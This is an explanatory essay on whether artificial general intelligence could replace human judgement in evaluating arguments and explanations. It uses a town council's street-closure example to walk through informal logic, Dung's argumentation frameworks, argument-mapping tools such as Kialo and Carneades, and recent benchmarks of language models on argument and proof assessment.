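# Can artificial general intelligence remove the need for human judgement in evaluating arguments and explanations?

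## What does a person judge when evaluating an argument or an explanation?

Evaluating an argument means deciding how well its reasons support its conclusion. Jurors do this, as do teachers marking essays, scientists reviewing papers and residents at a planning meeting. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, and since the 1970s a field called informal logic has studied how people argue in everyday language. Some programs can now draw maps of a discussion and compute which claims survive the attacks on them, but the user still has to decide which claims are relevant to which. AI has improved enough that people can seriously ask whether a machine could make those decisions too, and whether people could then stop making them.

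### Arguments and explanations

An argument offers reasons for or against a claim. An explanation is an account of why or how something is so, usually something people already accept as true. *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning* (Mayes, 2010) illustrates the difference with a dog. If someone doubts that the dog's leg is broken, "it won't put any weight on it" is an argument. If someone can see the break and asks how it happened, "a car hit it" is an explanation. The wording doesn't always show which one a speaker is giving. Someone who says "The dog's leg is broken. A car hit it" might be explaining the injury or citing it as evidence of a collision.

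An evaluator who confuses arguments with explanations will make wrong judgements. In another of Mayes's examples, a sports fan wants the coach to drop a play because it hardly ever works, and adds that the coach only calls it to please the crowd. The remark about the crowd is worthless as a further reason to drop the play, because the coach's motives have no bearing on whether it works. But the remark does explain why the coach keeps calling a play that hardly ever works, which someone hearing the argument might wonder.

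The opposite confusion, taking an explanation as evidence for what it explains, is more dangerous. If people are told that a higher minimum wage hurts the poor because employers respond by firing their lowest-paid staff, some will believe it, even though they have heard only a plausible mechanism and no evidence that the harm occurs. Mayes calls this the "Fallacy of the Convincing Explanation".

The boundary between arguments and explanations is not perfectly sharp. The usual test is whether the conclusion is already accepted, but people in the same room can differ about what is settled. Dufour (2017) discusses hard cases for this test in *Argument or Explanation*. Gascón objects that the standard criteria suit factual claims but neglect reasons for action, which is a problem because much public argument is about what to do. *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* also allows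 that a single passage can be both. The distinction is still useful because an evaluator has to know which question was open before deciding whether anyone has answered it.

### Validity and quality

One exact standard from logic is deductive validity. An argument is deductively valid if its premises (the reasons) cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) point out in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* that validity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good argument. "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, so Marie Curie was a physicist" is valid but useless to anyone who wonders whether she was a physicist. Many good arguments are invalid. For example, if a drug helped 900 of the first 1,000 patients, that is a strong reason to expect it to help the next one, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

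The most widely taught alternative comes from a 1977 textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who proposed three criteria. In a rough paraphrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, premises are acceptable when they are true or otherwise reasonable to grant. They are relevant when they lend any support to the conclusion, and sufficient when together they lend enough support to warrant accepting it. Blair later wrote in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the criteria keep a place in evaluation "but in much-modified roles".

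Hoffmann and Catrambone tried to find out how much of this any competent person would apply in the same way. Some of it certainly passes that test. For example, an argument that the benefits of early climate action outweigh the costs of doing nothing is bad, whoever reads it, if it never mentions those costs. But each harder case seemed to need another rule, and they doubt that any set of rules could cover every irrelevant premise. Many verdicts also depended on what the assessor happened to know.

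The three criteria were designed for one argument at a time. In a discussion, where people make many points and reply to one another, an evaluator also faces these decisions:

- **The relevance judgement:** does a point bear on the claim or question at issue?
- **The answer judgement:** does a reply meet the objection it responds to, or an explanation meet the question that prompted it?
- **The redundancy judgement:** does a point add anything to the points already made?

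The relevance judgement is close to Johnson and Blair's relevance criterion. The answer judgement matches Johnson's later requirement that a full argument deal with objections. The criteria barely cover redundancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists discarding digressions and repetition as preparation for testing an argument, so a fair amount of judging happens before the official evaluation begins.

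### Six remarks about a street

Suppose a town council asks residents whether it should close the main shopping street to cars. Six of them write in.

1. "Shops will sell more, because people on foot stop at windows and drivers don't."
2. "People who can't walk far will have no way to get to the pharmacy."
3. "About the pharmacy: there's a car park 400 metres away and it's never full."
4. "The council went wildly over budget on the new library."
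5. "People on foot will be safer, because they won't have to dodge drivers."
6. "Passing trade turns into purchases far more readily at walking pace."

The library remark is irrelevant. Hoffmann and Catrambone suggest testing relevance by switching the premise from true to false and seeing whether your view of the conclusion changes. If the library had come in under budget, the case for closing the street would be the same. But this verdict assumes that closing a street costs little more than some bollards and a few signs. If the plan includes repaving the whole street in granite, a record of overspending is directly relevant. And if the question were whether to re-elect the council, the same remark might be the best point of the six.

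The car-park reply doesn't answer the objection about the pharmacy, because someone who can't walk far can't walk 400 metres from a car park either. It seems to answer it because it is about access, may well be true, and gives drivers somewhere to go. To notice the problem, a reader needs a rough idea of how hard 400 metres is for a person with bad hips, which nobody in the exchange supplied. The same reply would work if the car park were within 40 metres. Even at 400 metres, it answers a different objection, that visitors from out of town will have nowhere to park.

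Hoffmann and Catrambone borrow a more obvious example of the same failure, in which someone claims that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada and an opponent shows that it isn't the biggest. Even if the opponent's evidence is flawless, it doesn't refute the claim about growth.

The remark about walking pace repeats the first remark in retail terms, using almost none of the same words. The remark about safety makes a separate point but shares "people on foot" and "drivers" with the first, so anyone counting shared words would get both cases wrong. The switching test doesn't help either, since the walking-pace remark is relevant. A better check is to ask what would still hold if the first remark were false. If people on foot don't buy more, the walking-pace remark is false too, but the safety remark is unaffected.

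Even that check can mislead, because refuting one point can undermine another that is different from it. Hoffmann and Catrambone discuss a man whose wet swimming suit and plastered-down hair are offered as signs that he has been swimming. If the suit turns out to be dry, the hair no longer suggests a swim, yet nobody would say the two signs make the same point. They conclude that deciding how the two premises relate depends on background knowledge about the world. The council's purpose also matters. It can strike the walking-pace remark if it wants a list of reasons, but it should count the remark if it wants to know how many residents expect the shops to gain.

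A person also judges an explanation by the question it is meant to answer. Suppose the council tries the closure for March and takings fall. "It rained most of the month" could be a good explanation of why takings were lower than in February, but it doesn't explain why they fell on this street and held up on the next one, which got the same rain.

People don't always agree on verdicts like these. *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation* (Wachsmuth, 2019) describes 320 arguments from online debate portals, which three annotators each scored from 1 to 3 on fifteen aspects of quality. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.47 on whether the premises were relevant to the conclusion, 0.42 on whether the argument helped to resolve the issue, and only 0.27 on whether it adequately rebutted potential counterarguments. The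 last figure probably overstates the disagreement, because the average score on that aspect was 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale, and alpha tends to be low when nearly all the scores are alike. A majority of the annotators agreed on 98% of the arguments. Still, the disagreement among annotators makes judging arguments "as well as people" a less precise standard than it sounds.

### Artificial general intelligence

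Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Researchers use different standards for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the models examined in 2025 did not meet that standard, which requires parity across every core ability, because they had wide knowledge but serious deficits in abilities such as long-term memory storage. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten faculties that include reasoning, memory and social cognition.

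The choice of comparison matters a good deal for judging arguments, because a system at the median of that sample of adults would judge a dispute between cardiologists poorly. The full range of human intellectual work includes the cardiologists' work, so we should hold an AGI to the more demanding standard.

Some people think AGI is already here. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of its new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential. We can ask what would follow if a system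 met the demanding standard without settling whether one already has.

AI's abilities at the end of 2026 are impressive but uneven. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. Rubinstein (2026) documents the checks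 on the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Models do less well on work without an answer key. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments.

### Ability, assurance and purpose

"Removing the need for human judgement" can mean that the machine judges as well as people do (ability), that people can know this without redoing the judging themselves (assurance), or that people have no other reason to judge (purpose). A machine could judge as well as people do without their being able to know it, and even if they knew it, they could still have other reasons to judge.

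The council could buy two AI systems, give both of them the six remarks, and find that one accepts the car-park reply as an answer to the pharmacy objection while the other rejects it. Even if the second system is right, and is as good as the best human judge on every question, the council doesn't know which of the two has that ability. Councillors could ask both systems for their reasons, but then they would have to weigh those reasons, which is the job they hoped to hand over. They could also look at each system's record, but a record is informative only where someone has independently established the right verdicts, and no one has done that for shopping streets.

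Mathematics does much better on assurance, but a proof can provide assurance without fully serving its purpose. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Rubinstein reports that four machine checks of the code finished without errors. Nobody has to judge the argument line by line to know that the theorem is true. Rubinstein has nonetheless drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with help from AI models, and it is still unfinished. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. Mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true, and they can't learn that from the checks.

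Similarly, a resident in the town who can no longer get to the pharmacy might accept that a machine weighed her objection correctly, and still expect the councillors who voted for the closure to be able to tell her why.

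## What do existing argument tools compute, and what do they leave to their users?

The town council could already use software that takes a list of arguments and works out which of them survive attacks from the others. Much of the theory behind it comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who wanted to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, leaves out the content of the arguments and records only which ones attack which others.

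### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, which is a list of pairs (A, B) meaning "A attacks B".

- An argument A is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set for which F(S) = S.

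If the list is finite, you can find the grounded extension by starting from the empty set and applying F until it adds nothing new. The first round adds the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later round adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set.

In Dung's example, two speakers whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise his either. The first ends the exchange by calling the second's government a terrorist government. The two complaints about recognition attack each other, the terrorism charge attacks the second speaker's complaint, and nothing attacks the charge. The procedure accepts the charge in round one and the first speaker's complaint in round two, then adds nothing in round three.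 The first speaker wins, and he would win even if the charge were false, because nobody objected to it.

Suppose a clerk enters two attacks among four of the remarks about the street: shops (read as "close the street, because shops will sell more"), pharmacy, car park and library. The pharmacy objection attacks the shops argument, and the car-park reply attacks the pharmacy objection. Round one admits the car park and the library, since nothing attacks either. The car-park reply attacks the shops argument's only attacker, so round two admits the shops argument and the case for closing the street stands.

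A second clerk knows that 400 metres is too far for someone with bad hips, and deletes the attack on the pharmacy objection. The pharmacy objection is now accepted in round one, which rules out the shops argument and reverses the verdict. The table shows two more ways to fill in the same form.

| Attacks entered | Grounded extension | Case for closing |
|---|---|---|
| pharmacy → shops, car park → pharmacy | car park, library, shops | stands |
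| pharmacy → shops | pharmacy, car park, library | falls |
| pharmacy → shops, shops → pharmacy | car park, library | undecided |
| pharmacy → shops, car park → pharmacy, library → shops | car park, library | falls |

All four calculations are correct, but they differ because the people filling in the form disagreed about whether the car-park reply answers the objection, whether the objection defeats the case for closing or only counts against it, and whether the library is relevant to the street.

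The library remark is in the grounded extension every time, because any argument that nobody attacks is included, even an irrelevant one. Repetition can cause trouble too. Suppose the second clerk adds the remark about walking pace as a separate argument for closing, and forgets to record that the pharmacy objection attacks it as well. The objection defeats the case based on shop sales, but the same case is still in the grounded extension in different words.

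Many real disputes are worse, because every argument has an attacker. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that reuses Dung's title 25 years later, reduces a debate about vaccination to four arguments. The first is for vaccination programmes because they save lives, and the second is against them because independent sources report serious side effects. In the third, medical organisations call those sources unreliable for lack of evidence. In the fourth, the sources call the organisations unreliable because of conflicts of interest. The first two arguments attack each other, as do the last two, and the third also attacks the second. The first round therefore admits no arguments, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined more permissive sets, called preferred extensions, but this debate has three that contradict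 one another.

Suppose a user decides that alleging a conflict of interest doesn't answer a complaint about missing evidence, and deletes that one attack. The software then accepts the organisations' complaint in round one and the argument for vaccination in round two. It could provide nothing useful until somebody made that answer judgement, which left little to compute.

Dung's theory leaves open where attacks come from, so none of this is a mistake in it. Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, note that identifying the relations between arguments can be easy and mechanical when a program builds the arguments from a formal knowledge base, but that in ordinary text it is as hard as finding the arguments. They describe a system called Capsule, which helps family doctors prescribe by drawing arguments for and against each drug from patient records and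 a standard database of treatments. In a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases, it improved their prescribing. Tools like this can work well where someone has already settled what counts against what, but no database does that for shopping streets.

### Who draws the links

Other tools keep more of an argument's content than Dung's frameworks do, but people still make the three judgements. One early example is the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Horst Rittel devised for open-ended planning problems. Its users raise issues, propose ideas to resolve them, and put forward arguments for and against each idea (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007, *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*). IBIS stores these entries, but a person has to decide that the library remark bears on the street closure, and has to read two entries to notice that they make the same point.

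Kialo, a debating website, arranges a discussion as a thesis with claims for and against it, each of which can have its own claims for and against. Whoever writes a claim chooses where to put it. According to Kialo's *Marking a Claim for Review*, users with editing rights can then mark it with up to two of eight labels, including "Unrelated" and "Duplicate claim". No label marks an objection as answered, so a user who thinks an objection fails can post a claim against it, and readers decide whether the reply works.

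To help users avoid duplicates, Kialo lists the existing claims with the most similar text as they type a new one. Kialo's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* warns that the list isn't exhaustive and advises users to look for duplicates themselves. For the remark about shops, the list would probably include the safety remark and miss the real duplicate, which is the remark about walking pace.

Users can also vote on a claim's impact, from 0 to 4. Kialo's *About Voting* defines impact as veracity plus relevance, and adds that a true claim with little relevance has little impact, but users choose the number themselves. According to Kialo's *Guided Voting*, if someone rates both a claim and an objection to it highly, the site flags the inconsistency for review. This is useful because checking hundreds of claims by hand would be tiring, but the software can't determine which of the two votes was wrong.

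Of these programs, Carneades most closely resembles real-life argument. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton designed it mainly for legal disputes. Every statement has a status (stated, questioned, accepted or rejected) and a proof standard it must meet. The weakest standard, "scintilla of evidence", requires at least one defensible argument in favour, meaning one whose premises all hold. "Best argument" requires a defensible argument in favour that outranks every defensible argument against. "Dialectical validity" requires a defensible argument in favour and none against.

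Gordon and colleagues run Carneades on a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony outranks the other, Carneades calculates that the plea succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence, but fails in a civil court, where the burden is on the defendant. A person could easily get this wrong, and the program works it out reliably. But someone has to tell the program which witness to believe, and Gordon and colleagues assign that task to the jury.

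Carneades also handles the answer judgement in more detail than Kialo does, because it keeps track of who has to answer. For example, if someone cites an expert, the scheme that Gordon and colleagues propose requires that person to show that the expert's opinion rests on evidence as soon as anyone asks whether it does. But a challenge to the expert's reliability has no effect until the challenger offers some evidence. A scheme's designers decide who must supply evidence for each question, which Gordon and colleagues call a policy issue. Somebody still has to rank or accept the answer once it is given. Carneades does almost nothing to detect redundancy, since it checks only whether two statements are syntactically equal. It therefore treats "Shops will sell more" and "passing trade turns into purchases" as different statements.

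Walton and Gordon were more optimistic about how far this approach can go. In the abstract of *Formalizing Informal Logic* (2015), they name Carneades as their model of choice and claim that formal systems can model almost all of ten basic characteristics of informal logic. They may well be right about modelling, but Carneades can represent that a premise bears on a conclusion, and work out what follows, only after a person has linked the two. The abstract of *Some Artificial Intelligence Tools for Argument Evaluation* (2016) makes the more modest claim that such systems can "assist a user to evaluate an argument".

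### Ideas with no unanswered criticism

Some philosophers recommend managing one's own beliefs in much the same way. Critical rationalism, which Karl Popper founded, holds that people can't justify their theories and don't need to, but should look for errors instead. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller (2007) proposes replacing the insoluble problem of what our theories are based on with the soluble problem of how to expose their shortcomings. In practice, this often means holding an idea tentatively, and only while it has no unanswered criticism. Dennis Hackethal defends his views on those grounds in an online discussion about animals: "I'm not aware of any criticisms I haven't addressed." He adds that he doesn't use credences (degrees of belief).

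The rule is attractive because it gives people a clear next step, finding a criticism or answering one, and doesn't require a foundation that nobody can supply. It is also close to Dung's method. A criticism is itself an idea that further criticism can defeat, so an idea is accepted when every criticism of it has been defeated by an accepted idea.

But the result then depends on what counts as "unanswered". A resident who wants the street closed can say that the car park answers the pharmacy objection. Under this rule, people can keep or reject almost any view, depending on how easily replies satisfy them. The rule also has no degrees. "Deliveries will take three minutes longer" is a true criticism of closing the street, and the only available answer is that three minutes doesn't matter much. The council can't give the delay a small weight under this rule, so somebody has to decide whether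 it counts as a criticism of the plan at all.

A critical rationalist could reply that "400 metres is too far for these people" is a criticism of the car-park reply, and that the council should enter it like any other. That's good advice, because it records the judgement where others can criticise it, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Someone still has to decide whether the new criticism succeeds, and if they enter their reasons for that decision, someone has to judge those as well.

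### Relevance from links alone

Perhaps a program could skip the content and recover relevance from the pattern of links. Google's original PageRank algorithm did something similar for web pages, ranking each page by how many important pages linked to it. Wachsmuth and two colleagues adapted it to arguments in 2017. In their version, a claim scores well if high-scoring claims serve as premises for it:

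score(c) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ score(p)/uses(p)

Here N is the number of claims, the sum runs over the claims p that support c, and uses(p) is the number of arguments in which p is a premise. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the links count.

*Structure or Content?* (Feger, Steimann and Meter, 2020) compared PageRank, which uses the links between arguments, with methods that use their words. Seven experts had ranked the benchmark's 110 arguments, which were for or against 32 conclusions, by how much their premises contributed to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. The paper measured each method's agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. PageRank scored 0.28. The best content-based method scored 0.47. It compares premises and conclusions using word meanings learned from which words tend to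 appear together. A method based on WordNet, a thesaurus of related concepts, scored 0.40. In the paper's own implementation of PageRank, agreement with the experts fell as α, the weight given to links, rose, and was highest when the links were ignored.

This is good evidence that link structure is a poor guide to relevance, but much weaker evidence that the content-based methods are good guides. Feger and colleagues tried nine new methods, each with four ways of combining the premises, on a benchmark with three or four arguments per conclusion, so one was likely to score high by luck. The best method's score fell from 0.47 to 0.20 when they removed the punctuation, even though punctuation probably has little bearing on relevance. BERT, the most sophisticated language model they tried, did no better than PageRank. The experts' agreement averaged only 0.36, so their judgements were a weak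 standard for testing any method.

Even if PageRank had performed best, it would have relied on existing links between nearly 18,000 arguments. Someone or something had to decide which claims support which before the algorithm could rank them.

### The Diablo Canyon map

The Society Library, a nonprofit run by Jamie Joyce, mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, the last nuclear power plant in California. By its own account, the team extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence by hand from over 5,000 references, ranging from seismic safety hearings to activists' TikToks. This took about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person, which is nearly an hour and a half per item. The map still wasn't finished when the grant ran out.

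Those figures come from Joyce's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a defence of argument maps written in reply to a blogger. Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite it in that blogger's style. Joyce reports that the Society Library now uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the old one. Whether the new maps are better depends on how accurately language models draw the links.

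### Alexander's case against argument maps

The blogger Scott Alexander gives out grants, and he always turns down the many applicants who want to fix debate with software. He gives several reasons in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, and a better evaluator would address some of them.

He first claims that real arguments don't fit the diagrams. For example, even if it is true that "lockdowns hurt the economy", it doesn't follow that lockdowns are bad until someone has worked out how large the harm is, weighed it against the benefits of a specific proposal, and adopted some theory of what is good. Someone else might reject lockdowns on civil-rights grounds, whatever the harms and benefits. A diagram with a few circles and arrows leaves all this out, and one with enough circles to show it is no longer much help.

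Joyce accepts the description and says that this cascade of questions *is* the argument map. Each question gets its own entry, with its own evidence and objections, and the Society Library's maps have more than twenty kinds of link, including "presupposes" and "makes less probable". Joyce seems right, since a big enough map can hold everything on Alexander's list, but building one takes a lot of labour. A better evaluator would help a great deal with that, because it could draw thousands of links and estimate the size of each effect for very little money. It wouldn't settle whether civil rights should outweigh the economy, since people who agree about every effect can still want different things.

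Alexander also doubts that mapping would find the real disagreement. He says arguments rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, and even a fallacy can carry useful information. His example is dismissing what the broadcaster Alex Jones says about the Sandy Hook school shooting because Jones is a liar. This is technically an *ad hominem*, but Alexander knows little about Jones's specific arguments, so it is reasonable for him to judge them by Jones's general dishonesty. The point's relevance depends on what else the listener knows, and an editor tidying a map could easily delete it as unrelated.

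His stronger example is a panel discussion on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, while others don't really trust theoretical arguments and start from the assumption that things rarely change very fast. Neither group is making a factual error that a map could expose. Joyce concedes that the crux is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence. If some ways of weighing evidence are better than others, a good enough evaluator could identify them, which no existing tool does. But both camps would have to believe the evaluator, and people who distrust theoretical arguments might well distrust its arguments too.

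Alexander suspects that argument maps help only people with poor working memory and complicate things for everyone else. Joyce answers that everyone's working memory is poor relative to a debate with thousands of entries, which is why people invented writing. This is a fair reply, but the Diablo Canyon map is too large to fit on one screen, and a map that no one can take in doesn't by itself relieve anyone's memory. An evaluator could pick out the thirty entries that matter for a particular decision, but the reader would then be relying on its judgements of relevance without having seen the other 5,832.

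Alexander thinks finding users is the hardest problem. Such an app needs two people who want to argue about the same thing at the same time, and he doubts that many people want to argue at all, because they want to attack the other side and be agreed with. Joyce answers that the users are people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. Joyce lists some, including a mediator helping cities with ballot decisions. For that audience, a better evaluator removes the need to match opponents, because one machine can present both sides. It doesn't help people who would rather win than learn the answer, and Joyce doesn't claim that maps help them either.

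Alexander says that no mechanical change to the way people argue has caught on in two thousand years, and that the nearest thing is r/changemyview, an online forum where people simply argue. Joyce cites Plato's dialogues, legal briefs and the *Summa Theologica*, which Thomas Aquinas laid out as objections followed by replies, as counterexamples. These show that structure helps a careful writer, but they are poor examples of a mechanism, because Aquinas decided for himself when he had answered an objection. The historical record is also weaker evidence against future tools than Alexander suggests, because every tool in it relied on people to make the judgements. A machine that made those judgements well would be more likely to succeed if earlier tools failed because the work was slow and dull, but not if they failed because few people wanted the result.

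Joyce would be content for the maps to become unnecessary, and writes that the Society Library exists to keep this kind of inquiry going until language models can do it "reliably and auditably on their own". Of these two conditions, auditability is harder to drop, because Joyce values a map mainly as a record that other people can check, and checking it means deciding whether its links hold.

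## How well do present AI systems make these judgements?

Researchers have mostly used narrower tasks, such as "relation detection" and "key point matching", to test how well language models can draw links like those in Joyce's maps. These tasks are close to the relevance, answer and redundancy judgements, but not the same. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 such tasks from 33 earlier datasets and tests eleven language models on them. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, did best. The table gives its scores when the prompt included four worked examples.

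| Skill | One of its tasks | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Does one of these sentences support or attack the other? | 0.597 |
| Assessing perspectives | Does this key point summarise this argument? | 0.664 |
| Reasoning | Which of 13 fallacies does this sentence commit? | 0.560 |
| Assessing quality | Is the first argument better than the second? | 0.477 |
| Writing | Write a counterargument to this post. | 0.865 |

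Except for writing, the scores are averages of macro F1. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall R is the share of cases with that label that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is its average over the labels. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels and about 0.25 with four, so you can't compare scores between tasks with different numbers of labels. The writing score is on a different scale. It measures how close the model's text is in meaning to a reference text, and even the weakest model scored 0.79.

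GPT-4.1 is well behind the frontier of late 2026, so these scores are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to what AI can do now. Ajjour and colleagues also allowed the models only 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, when they asked for step-by-step reasoning on tasks with fixed labels, and they replaced any missing answer with a random label. Qwen3-32b, which tends to reason at length, ran out of tokens in 78% of the cases that tested reasoning.

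### Relevance

Relation detection is the obvious proxy for the relevance judgement. The model reads part of a court judgment and two sentences close together in it, then decides whether one supports or attacks the other. ArgBench classes this as a mining task. GPT-4.1's mining average probably understates its ability to judge relevance, because four of the sixteen mining tasks require it to divide a document into argumentative and other passages, and it gets credit only where its divisions exactly match the annotators'. It scored 0.212 on one of these four.

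A bigger problem is that the correct label in relation detection depends on what the writer intended. The resident mentioned the library as a reason against closing the street, so an annotator would probably label the two as related. A model that labelled them "not related", because the library has no bearing on the street, would be marked wrong even though its judgement of relevance was correct.

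Another mining task avoids this problem. Given a motion and a sentence from Wikipedia, the model must decide whether anyone could use the sentence as evidence for or against the motion. This is very nearly the relevance judgement, but without the context. A one-line motion wouldn't mention the granite paving that could make the library's budget relevant, so a model could do well on this task and still misjudge the library remark.

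### Redundancy

In ArgBench's argument similarity task, the model gives a pair of arguments one of four labels, from "high similarity" to "different topics". GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 without worked examples. Mistral-22b, a far smaller model, scored 0.636 after training on other pairs from the same dataset, but only 0.468 after training on the rest of ArgBench. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be learning where these particular annotators drew the line between "some" and "high" similarity.

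Key point matching is closer to what the council needs. Given the key point "shops would earn more", a model should match the remarks about people who stop at windows and about walking pace, and reject the one about safety.

But two arguments can share a key point without either being redundant. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that takings in the next town rose by a tenth after a similar closure. This remark also comes under "shops would earn more", but the council shouldn't strike it, because it is the only one of the three that offers any evidence. To recognise this, a model has to work out what each remark adds, which the matching task doesn't require.

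### Answers

None of the 46 tasks requires judging whether a reply succeeds. Telling attacks from supports isn't enough to judge this, since the car-park reply is plainly an attack on the pharmacy objection but still fails.

The closest task is warrant identification, in which the model sees a reason, a claim and two candidate warrants (unstated assumptions that might connect them), and picks the one that makes the claim follow. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.908 on this when given worked examples. The warrant behind the car-park reply is that people who can't walk far can manage 400 metres. A model that can pick out this assumption has done the step a hasty reader skips, but it still has to notice that the assumption is false.

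Debates are full of replies, so judging a whole debate might test the answer judgement indirectly. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to rank by strength the arguments in 19 online debates and the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave the models the arguments in their original order, but didn't show which replied to which. They compared the rankings with those of QuAD, a relative of Dung's method that scores arguments instead of accepting or rejecting them. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporters raise its score and attackers lower it, and stronger ones change it more.

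With a plain instruction, the models' rankings barely correlated with QuAD's. Kendall's tau averaged 0.09 on the online debates and 0.08 on the play. Adding three worked examples that spelled out the attacks and supports raised these figures to 0.42 and 0.26. Even with the examples, agreement was lower on the longer acts of the play. Tau was 0.35 on the act with 11 arguments, but only 0.19 and 0.25 on the acts with 33 and 39.

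These are poor results, but it isn't clear that a good judge would have done much better. QuAD doesn't take the content of the arguments into account. A silly remark that everybody ignored keeps its score of 0.5, so it outranks a good argument with one attacker and no supporters, much as the library remark was accepted under every calculation in Dung's framework. A model that ranked the arguments on their merits would be marked down. The drop on longer debates is more worrying, because it suggests that after a few dozen turns these models lost track of who was replying to whom, which a judge has to know to evaluate the replies.

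Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, used people's ratings as the standard instead. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each of 631 debate speeches, about 600 words long, from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and older software had written the rest or assembled them, sometimes from human-written arguments. To test whether a model could stand in for a person, the researchers replaced one annotator in a pair with a model and checked whether agreement fell. It didn't fall with some of the 23 models, and it rose with Qwen-72B. The reasoning model o3 did worse than several older models, although it is stronger on most tasks.

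An opening speech doesn't answer an opponent, so this tells us about judging overall quality and very little about judging replies. Qwen-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, as the annotators did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive, and that averaging fifteen people's ratings smooths out extreme verdicts. The annotators may also have been too kind to fluent nonsense. We can't use their ratings to decide between these explanations, because the accuracy of those ratings is in doubt.

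### Grading proofs

Mathematics is a cleaner test of the answer judgement, because people largely agree on what a proof has to do. A program can check proofs written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose, which somebody has to read and check.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap models grade 1,000 AI-written solutions to Olympiad-style problems, giving each model a correct solution for reference. A human expert had already marked every attempt out of 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or more as a pass. When a proof passed only if all three models passed it, the panel agreed with the expert on 879 proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 659, so the raw figure overstates the panel's skill, but Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was still a respectable 0.725.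 On a sample of 200, the best of the cheap models did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at as little as a hundredth of the price.

The panel may have been right in some of the 121 disputes. Grayzel gave 40 of them to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without revealing either verdict. It agreed with the panel in 18 and with the human in 22. It usually accepted the outline of a proof and based its verdict on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, a question human graders also have to decide.

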